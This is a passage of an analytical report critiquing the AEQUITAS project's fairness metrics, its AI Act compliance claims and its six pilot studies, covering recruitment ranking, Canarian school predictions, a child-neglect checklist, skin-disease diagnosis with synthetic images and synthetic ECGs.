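| Weighted average | | | 38.9% | 23.3% | 15.6 |

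The CDD for the better-off group is therefore 15.6 points. Calegari gives an unconditioned DD of 4.2, but the same counts give about 7.8, because better-off pupils received 1,137 of the 3,439 unfavourable predictions (33.1%) and 1,551 of the 6,144 favourable ones (25.2%). The CDD in this example is thus about twice the DD, rather than nearly four times as Calegari's figure implies.

Oddly, the group labelled advantaged does worse in the table. Among pupils with the most educated mothers, 58% of the better-off and 81% of the others received a favourable prediction. Calegari doesn't explain this, and a mislabelled column wouldn't account for it. If the group labels were swapped, nearly all the poorer pupils would have mothers at the highest level of education. If the predictions were swapped, the remaining pupils would do worse the more educated their mothers were. The cause may be in the data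 cleaning or the model. Until someone finds it, the example is more useful for showing how the formula works than as evidence of unfairness in Canarian schools.

It's also unclear which pupils a low prediction harms. Calegari worries that schools will wrongly label pupils as weak. But the pilot was partly meant to find pupils who need extra teaching, and for them a low prediction could be the favourable outcome.

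Only 8 of the 2,688 better-off pupils have mothers below the highest level of education. Indices of socio-economic status usually include parents' education, so the context and the protected attribute partly measure the same thing. The lower three levels therefore have almost no better-off pupils to compare with the others, yet their 4,179 pupils are included in the average as having practically no disparity. This lowers the average to 15.6 points, compared with 27.6 at the top level. With the tolerance of 20 points that Calegari used, the classifier passes, though it would fail in the only subgroup where a comparison is possible.

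A tolerance of 20 points is generous. In the agency's other test, with 200 men and 100 women, disparate impact was 0.60, well below the 0.80 required by the 80% rule. Women were 37% of the rejected applicants and 23% of the shortlist, so the DD was about 14 points and the software would still count as fair under the 20-point tolerance. Calegari leaves the choice of tolerance open because she wants legal experts to make the final judgement.

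### Choosing the context

The choice of context can reverse the result. Calegari also tested a model that predicted pupils' final grades in Portuguese at two schools in Portugal, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the share of classifiers that were fair at the 20-point tolerance.

| Context | Portuguese pupils, by sex | Canarian pupils, by socio-economic status |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.84 |
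| Weekly study time | 0.51 | Not reported |
| Mother's education | 0 | 0.91 |
| Father's education | 0 | 0.93 |

Calegari concludes from the 0.51 that sex has no significant effect on performance once study time is taken into account, but almost half of the classifiers still had a gap of 20 points or more. The zeros are harder to interpret, since a pupil's sex should have little to do with how educated the parents are. The test used only about 195 pupils, 30% of the 649 in the dataset. Splitting them by five levels of parental education and then by pass or fail must leave some subgroups tiny, so noise may explain part of the result.

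The scores don't match the formula exactly, either. With 400 thresholds, every score should be a multiple of 0.0025. The unrounded figures in the paper instead fit 47 and 160 out of 313 thresholds for the Portuguese pupils, and 205, 220 and 225 out of 243 for the Canarian ones. The code probably skipped thresholds at which all pupils landed on the same side. That would be sensible, but it means the two datasets are scored on different sets of thresholds. A more practical problem is that FairRateCDD counts every threshold equally, while a school that offers tutoring will use only one, so a model could score 0.93 and still be unfair at the threshold the school uses.

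The most serious objection to conditioning is that it can make discrimination look justified. The agency's DD fell from 21.5 points to zero once the comparison took the forklift licence into account, but those figures can't show whether the job needs one. If the work rarely involves a forklift, or if employers mostly pay for men to take the course, the discrimination happens through the licence.

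This matters in court because the claimant in an EU discrimination case first presents facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to justify its practice. An agency that reports only a CDD conditioned on the licence has already assumed that the licence is a justified criterion, and the claimant may never see the 21.5-point gap. AEQUITAS considers the conditioned figures "easier to defend" and counts this as an advantage.

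Calegari replies that the context must come from EU directives and the case law of the Court of Justice, with input from the people involved. The principle is convincing and would rule out an irrelevant licence, but her experiments didn't apply it very strictly. For the Canarian data, experts picked the ten characteristics they thought affected marks the most, rather than those the law accepts as a justification. For the Portuguese data, she used every column except sex and the grade itself. Anyone who tries some thirty contexts has a good chance of finding one that makes a system look fair. It would be safer to fix the context in writing before the test and always publish the unconditioned figure next to the conditioned one.

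### What a pass means under the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. A well-documented AEQUITAS test would be useful evidence that a provider had taken these steps. The project goes further and calls its results "compliance-ready evidence".

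Passing AEQUITAS's fairness tests doesn't establish that a system complies with the EU AI Act. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but AEQUITAS isn't such a standard. The Act also requires risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, most of which a fairness metric can't test. Providers of recruitment and education systems generally assess their own compliance, so no outside body would necessarily check how they had chosen the metric or the context.

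A system can also comply with the AI Act and still break discrimination law, which has applied to recruiters for decades, whether or not they use software. In the education pilot, even an accurately measured gap between richer and poorer pupils would not by itself support a claim under the EU's equality directives. These cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not socio-economic status, although the Charter does mention social origin and property.

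The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The agency's ranking software belongs to the first category, and a skin-diagnosis tool sold as a medical device would probably belong to the second. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the original bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025.

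The same amendments make some AEQUITAS tests easier to run lawfully. The agency can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm Steptoe explains that the permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI, if they need the data to prevent unlawful discrimination or other specified risks. Data on sex and age isn't specially protected in this way, so testing for bias by sex or age doesn't depend on the new article.

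AEQUITAS makes one clear legal error in its analysis of the education pilot when it warns that the system may be profiling pupils, "which is a practice prohibited under the AI Act". The Act bans only some uses of profiling, such as predicting from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime. Elsewhere, profiling leads to stricter duties. Some systems in a high-risk area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they only do a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people. Predicting a child's marks from a family questionnaire almost certainly is profiling. If schools used the result to steer a child's education, the system would therefore be high-risk, but lawful if it met the requirements.

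### Sandboxes and the Italian AI Factory

AEQUITAS also calls itself a "pre-regulatory sandbox". It differs from a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, which a public authority sets up and supervises. A company that follows the authority's guidance there in good faith is protected from fines under the Act and can use the authority's exit report to help show compliance. A company that runs the Experimenter on its own machines gets neither benefit.

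The project's accounts of its use in official schemes differ. In October 2025 the consortium, led by the University of Bologna, announced that EUSAIR, the EU sandbox initiative, and IT4LIA, the Italian AI Factory, would integrate AEQUITAS. The overview of the pilots describes both integrations only as possible. In the closing summary on CORDIS, the consortium wrote that EU guidance on sandboxes for member states had already taken up its methods, and that integration into the Italian AI Factory was under way. None of these accounts names the guidance document, a sandbox that uses the methods, or a service that IT4LIA offers with them, so the claims of official use rest on the project's own statements.

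## What the six pilot studies found

The pilots were meant to show that these methods work on real organisations' data. Only the education and dermatology pilots led to papers with fairness figures for models with and without a repair. AEQUITAS describes the two recruitment pilots almost entirely in words. The other two, on child neglect and heart monitoring, ended up testing something other than a biased AI system.

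### Adecco: a ranking that favours people who live nearby

Adecco's software extracts information from CVs, compares it with a job's requirements and gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates. Borghesi (2023), in *AEQUITAS. WP7. USE CASE HR1. DESC. v1.0*, released the pilot's data for anyone to download. According to *Dataset and use-case context*, a page of the master's-thesis notebook on candidate screening, the data cover one day of recommendations, with the ten best matches for each job. They presumably leave out people who never reached a top ten. If so, the data can show how the software orders the candidates on a list, but not whether women are less likely to get onto one.

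The clearest finding came from the Information Flow Model (IFM) rather than a fairness metric. The matching software combines two scores for how well a candidate fits the job, then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the distance to the employer. If two candidates score 80 and 75 and the first lives far away, a factor of 0.9 would cut her score to 72 and put her second. Brännström and colleagues found that this distance rule was the only path to a discriminatory outcome inside the software that no safeguard blocked. The rule could disadvantage whole groups where rich and poor, or different ethnic groups, live in different areas. The researchers recommended removing it, adapting it to the vacancy, or simulating its effects.

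The software turned out to exclude other suspected sources of bias. It doesn't record employment dates, so it can't penalise a gap for parental leave. It also ignores the names of universities and past employers, and it strips gendered language from CVs and job descriptions. But these safeguards don't affect recruiters' own ideas of what the client wants. AEQUITAS adds that recruiters often infer seniority from age.

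The interviews also showed that recruiters misunderstood the tool. They saw it mainly as a search tool, while its developers saw it as a ranking tool. Recruiters didn't know that if the client has supplied a job description, the tool discards the one they write. They also couldn't see the scores, so two nearly identical candidates could look far apart on the list. The Umeå team recommended showing recruiters the partial scores.

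These findings concern where bias could enter, but the IFM can't measure whether it does. A separate experiment on Adecco's CV screening casts some doubt on the closed paths. In that experiment, the gender associations of words such as "nurse" and "engineer" skewed the matching, and CVs with unconventional wording tended to score lower. Neutralising gendered terms reduced the gaps between groups but didn't remove them. AEQUITAS gives no figures for this experiment.

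A union representative and a human rights activist from Period Think Tank objected to the IFM's non-normative definition of bias, which covers only departures from a process's intended function. Adecco's developers included the distance rule deliberately, so a strict reading of the definition would not count it as bias, however many people it excluded. The IFM can still record the harm as "impact", and the two critics accepted that the model was useful for revealing social problems. But a company could truthfully report that a process designed to discriminate had no bias in the IFM's sense.

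The team used the experimentation environment to try Correlation Remover, adversarial debiasing and Prejudice Remover, which penalises biased predictions during training. AEQUITAS reports that adversarial debiasing "consistently delivered the best trade-off" between fairness and performance. Its account refers to plots in separate experiment reports but gives no fairness or accuracy scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

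### Akkodis: five years of hiring records

The second recruitment pilot examined hiring records instead of a ranking tool. Akkodis, which recruits engineers and other technical staff in Italy, exported 21,377 entries from its hiring system, covering 2019 to 2023. The 40 columns include candidates' sex, age, region, skills and interview results. The copy on the research archive Zenodo has restricted access (Akkodis, 2024).

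The records contain a separate entry for each step of a candidate's hiring process. AEQUITAS considered this an advantage because the entries could show where unequal treatment began, for instance in the first interview or the technical assessment. However, the code in AEQUITAS's *Akkodis Dataset Analysis* keeps only the last entry for each person, which leaves 12,263 rows. That entry should still show how far each candidate got.

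The team also deleted citizenship because it could have revealed who people were. That was probably right for privacy, but the project considered country of origin one of the four characteristics most exposed to recruiters' bias.

The project overview lists FaUCI, the project's own mitigation method, among the techniques for this pilot. The pilot's account includes no FaUCI results and no selection rates for men and women. It refers readers to separate experiment reports.

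### Education: separating effort from circumstances

The education agency of the Canary Islands tested pupils in mathematics, Spanish and English over four school years, from 2015–16 to 2018–19. It also surveyed pupils, parents, teachers and head teachers. Each of the dataset's 83,857 rows covers one pupil in one grade, so some pupils appear more than once. A model that predicts later results from third-grade data could help schools choose pupils for extra teaching or for programmes for high achievers.

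For this pilot, economists at La Laguna helped develop a method called socio-economic residualization. It comes from research on inequality of opportunity, which treats differences as unfair if they result from circumstances that a person can't control. Marrero, Marrero and colleagues, in *AI-fairness and equality of opportunity*, presented it at the project's 2024 workshop. It has three steps:

1. Predict each pupil's third-grade mathematics score from circumstances such as the parents' education, the number of books at home and the type of school.
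2. Subtract this prediction from the actual score, and call the remainder "effort".
3. Use both parts to model the sixth-grade score, then give every pupil the same average value for circumstances, so that only effort separates them.

Suppose Ana scores 520 in third grade and Luis scores 480. Ana's circumstances predict 560 and Luis's predict 440. The method treats the difference between actual and predicted scores as effort, so Ana's effort is −40 and Luis's is +40. If each point of effort adds 0.6 points to the sixth-grade score and the average is 500, the method gives Ana 476 and Luis 524, ranking Luis higher although Ana did better on the third-grade test.

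In its linear form, this method uses the same arithmetic as Correlation Remover. It adjusts the earlier test score and treats every circumstance as a protected attribute. The economists mainly added a reason for choosing those attributes.

The researchers then checked how many pupils from the actual top and bottom quarters each model had placed correctly. The table shows the results by father's education.

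| Model | Top quarter, father has higher education | Top quarter, other pupils | Bottom quarter, father has higher education | Bottom quarter, other pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade score only | 58% | 45% | 39% | 51% |
| Score and circumstances | 68% | 36% | 24% | 57% |
| Circumstances only | 67% | 10% | 2% | 46% |
| Effort only | 46% | 49% | 55% | 43% |

For awarding a scholarship, the effort model looks much fairer than the simplest model. It identifies 46% of the top pupils in the advantaged group and 49% in the other group, compared with 58% and 45% for the simplest model. Most of the change comes from worse results for the advantaged group, which drops 12 points while the other group gains four.

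The method may do harm if it is used to allocate extra teaching. The simplest model identifies 51% of the struggling pupils whose fathers have less education, but the effort model identifies only 43%, because it has removed the information that showed these children were at risk. Marrero and colleagues describe the effort model's ratios between groups as very close to 1 for every characteristic, but they range from 0.78, for father's education in the bottom quarter, to 1.12. The researchers also call their metric equalized odds, but it compares only the pupils each model correctly identifies and leaves out false alarms.

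A deeper problem is that "effort" here means everything the listed circumstances fail to predict, including a long illness, an unusually good teacher or a bad night's sleep before the test. A school that took the word literally could blame a child for being ill. Marrero and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder includes unobserved circumstances and use the word to simplify the notation.

Missing answers make this worse, because about 20–40% of pupils in each year group have no family questionnaire. AEQUITAS warns that these may more often be pupils with low marks or from immigrant families. The questionnaire records the parents' education and the number of books at home, which account for 71% of what circumstances explain in the scores. If a team filled the gaps with average values, a poor child whose parents didn't reply would appear to have average circumstances and low effort. If the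 team dropped these pupils, the method would be untested on many of the children it was meant to help.

The IFM analysis also found that the data don't record which pupils received extra help, though Canarian schools apparently already give it to some. If tutoring helped many weak third-graders catch up, a model trained on their later marks would predict that weak third-graders recover without help.

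AEQUITAS reports that residualization balanced fairness and accuracy better than Correlation Remover and Learned Fair Representations, but again gives no figures. The workshop paper doesn't compare residualization with either method.

### Child neglect: a checklist instead of a prediction

At the Sant'Orsola hospital in Bologna, the original idea was an AI system that would help doctors identify neglected or abused children. The team gave up on prediction because the hospital had too little suitable data and the subject was so sensitive. Instead, it used language models to extract rules from clinical manuals, and experts checked the results. This produced five questions for emergency doctors:

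- Does the explanation fit the injuries?
- Did the family delay seeking care without a good reason?
- Are there signs of neglect, such as malnutrition or poor hygiene?
- Does the medical history contain contradictions?
- Do the child and the carer behave unusually towards each other?

Evaluators applied the checklist by hand to 35 anonymised cases, 17 of confirmed neglect or abuse and 18 controls. They flagged all 17 confirmed cases and wrongly flagged two controls. AEQUITAS reports an accuracy of about 89%, but two errors in 35 cases make it 94%. The team probably mislabelled another measure as accuracy, because 89% matches both the share of controls correctly cleared (16 of 18) and the share of flagged cases that were confirmed (17 of 19).

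The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. A checklist that missed one case in six would still catch all 17 cases about 5% of the time. Doctors may also have confirmed the original cases by looking for the same signs on the checklist, which would make the checklist look more accurate than it is.

The team then had GPT-3.5-Turbo, a long-superseded OpenAI model, answer the five questions from the records of more than 21,000 admissions. It found most of the known cases, with a false positive rate of around 5%. If that rate applies to all admissions, the model wrongly flagged roughly 1,000 of them. Even if 100 of the 21,000 cases involved neglect and the model found every one, about nine in ten flags would be wrong. Each wrong flag could lead to questions about an innocent family.

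Many errors came from the fifth question, because the model wrongly classified emotional or ambiguous language in doctors' notes as suspicion. Giving it five worked examples made its flags more reliable. A current model would probably handle such language better, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AI can do on this task today. The team concluded that full automation was unsuitable. AEQUITAS treats false alarms as a problem mainly for the automated version, although the manual test wrongly flagged 2 of 18 controls (11%).

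The pilot was supposed to reduce bias against poor families and ethnic minorities, but its account doesn't break down any result by income or ethnicity. This is a serious omission, since poverty can also cause poor hygiene or a late visit to the doctor. Deciding against a predictive system was probably sensible, but it is still unknown whether the checklist is fair.

### Skin disease: artificial pictures of darker skin

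The dermatology pilot has the most detailed published results. Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues used about 8,000 photographs of 273 children at Sant'Orsola, taken by doctors with ordinary cameras (*AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images*, 2026). The pilot's page on the AEQUITAS site mentions only about 300 images, which may actually be the number of children. The photographs show nine conditions, including scabies, chickenpox and several kinds of rash. Most of the children had light skin, and only three of the conditions had any examples on brown or dark skin.

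The team cut the photographs into small squares and estimated skin tone from the colour of the healthy skin. This method sometimes classified a light-skinned child as dark-skinned when the photograph was badly lit. The team then adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using only 14 to 29 real pictures for each combination of disease and skin tone. It added the artificial pictures to the training data of a Swin Transformer, a type of neural network for images, and tested the network on real pictures only.

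The researchers tried three amounts of artificial data. "Fewest" raised the number of pictures of brown and dark skin to match the least common of the other four skin tones, "balanced" made each about a sixth of all the pictures, and "most" raised their numbers to match the most common tone.

| Result | No artificial pictures | Fewest | Balanced | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, brown and dark skin | 91.2% | 91.0% | 89.5% | 91.3% |
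| Accuracy, lighter skin | 91.3% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| Average equalized odds ratio | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Diseases with an equalized odds ratio of at least 0.80 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Diseases with disparate impact outside 0.80–1.25 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The smallest addition worked best. It made error rates more equal for most diseases but lowered accuracy on lighter skin by about one point. For scabies, the equalized odds ratio rose from 0.18 to 0.49, which is still poor, and for one type of rash it fell from 0.76 to 0.56. Disparate impact got slightly worse by the count in the table, but it is a questionable measure here because if more of the dark-skinned children in the data really had scabies, a perfect classifier would diagnose it more often in that group.

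These figures don't match the project's summary, in which disparate impact rose from around 0.5–0.7 to 0.8–1.0 across all diseases. In the 2026 paper, the values without artificial pictures already ranged from 0.77 to 1.32. The summary may describe a different experiment, but it doesn't identify which one.

*Addressing Bias and Data Scarcity in AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis*, an earlier paper from 2025 by Bellatreccia, Zama and colleagues, also tested a smaller network trained from scratch. The largest addition of artificial pictures raised this network's accuracy from 78.2% to 82.1% on darker skin and from 76.8% to 81.4% on lighter skin. Its average equalized odds ratio rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Accuracy improved at least as much on lighter skin, so the artificial pictures probably helped partly by making the network less prone to memorising its training data.

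Memorisation is also the main reason to doubt the results. The team split the data by square, not by child, so pieces of the same photograph could end up in both the training and test data. The dataset contained only one dark-skinned child with a particular rash, and the network did remarkably well on that combination, but it may have learned to recognise that child's skin. The researchers tried splitting by child, but with so few patients the results varied too much.

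Bellatreccia and colleagues argue that the narrower gaps are still informative even if the accuracy figures are not. This is only partly convincing, because the image generator was trained on pictures of the same few children, so its output may have given the network extra training on patients who appeared in the test. The researchers also call for tests on new patients and write that their findings "do not justify claims of clinical readiness". Computer scientists had reviewed the artificial pictures, but dermatologists had not yet validated them.

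The IFM analysts raised a more basic question about whether the tool was worth building. If parents used it at home and it missed a serious illness, they could be falsely reassured and delay treatment. If family doctors used it, they could catch such mistakes, but the family would already have made the visit the tool was supposed to save. The analysts advised the team to reconsider whether to go ahead.

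### Heart monitoring: a test without the heart signals

The Philips pilot dealt with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. ECGs vary with sex, age and ethnic background, so software trained mostly on older men may work less well for young women. Philips developed a confidential algorithm that generates artificial ECGs, both healthy and abnormal, and adds noise like that caused by a badly placed electrode. Philips' dataset, *Aequitas WP7 Use Case HC2 Synthetic ECG Data 1.0* (2025), contains 107 segments, and outsiders can't freely download it.

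These signals have no sex, age or ethnicity attached, so the team couldn't test them for bias. It used the patient details from a small public ECG database instead. AEQUITAS gives the number of patients as 32 in one place and 75 in another, and calls the exercise a "toy example". The team generated ten artificial patients for every combination of sex and diagnosis. Disparate impact then moved close to 1, as it was bound to, because the new data contained equal numbers of men and women with each diagnosis.

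The pilot's workshop was about yet another system, the unbuilt one for intensive care, so no part of the pilot tested whether Philips's artificial signals make heart monitoring fairer. AEQUITAS is still "sure" that an internal analysis at Philips would show that the signals reduce or prevent bias.

### The 5% threshold

AEQUITAS's main general finding from its tests on polarised datasets is that improvements level off once a group makes up less than about 5% of the data. Only two of the six pilots support that figure, although AEQUITAS presents the finding as a lesson from the pilots as a whole. In education, residualization began to fail below about 5%, and in dermatology, artificial pictures helped less at about the same point. The Adecco tests also found a decline when groups became very small, but their account gives no percentage. The accounts of the other three pilots report no such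 threshold.

Neither supporting pilot's account gives the measurements on each side of 5%, so readers cannot tell whether fairness drops suddenly there or declines gradually. The dermatology account is also inconsistent. It says the gains last under moderate imbalance, but elsewhere concludes from a severely unbalanced test that "even minimal underrepresentation" leads to discriminatory results.

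The general idea is sound, because a method can't learn much about people who are barely in the data. A single percentage is less plausible, because the same share can mean very different numbers of people. In the education data, 5% is about 4,200 records, while in the dermatology data it is about 14 children. If an outcome's true rate is 30%, the typical random error in measuring it is less than one percentage point with 4,200 independent records and about 12 points with 14 children. An organisation that wants to know whether a repair will work should therefore count the people in its smallest group as well as calculate their share.
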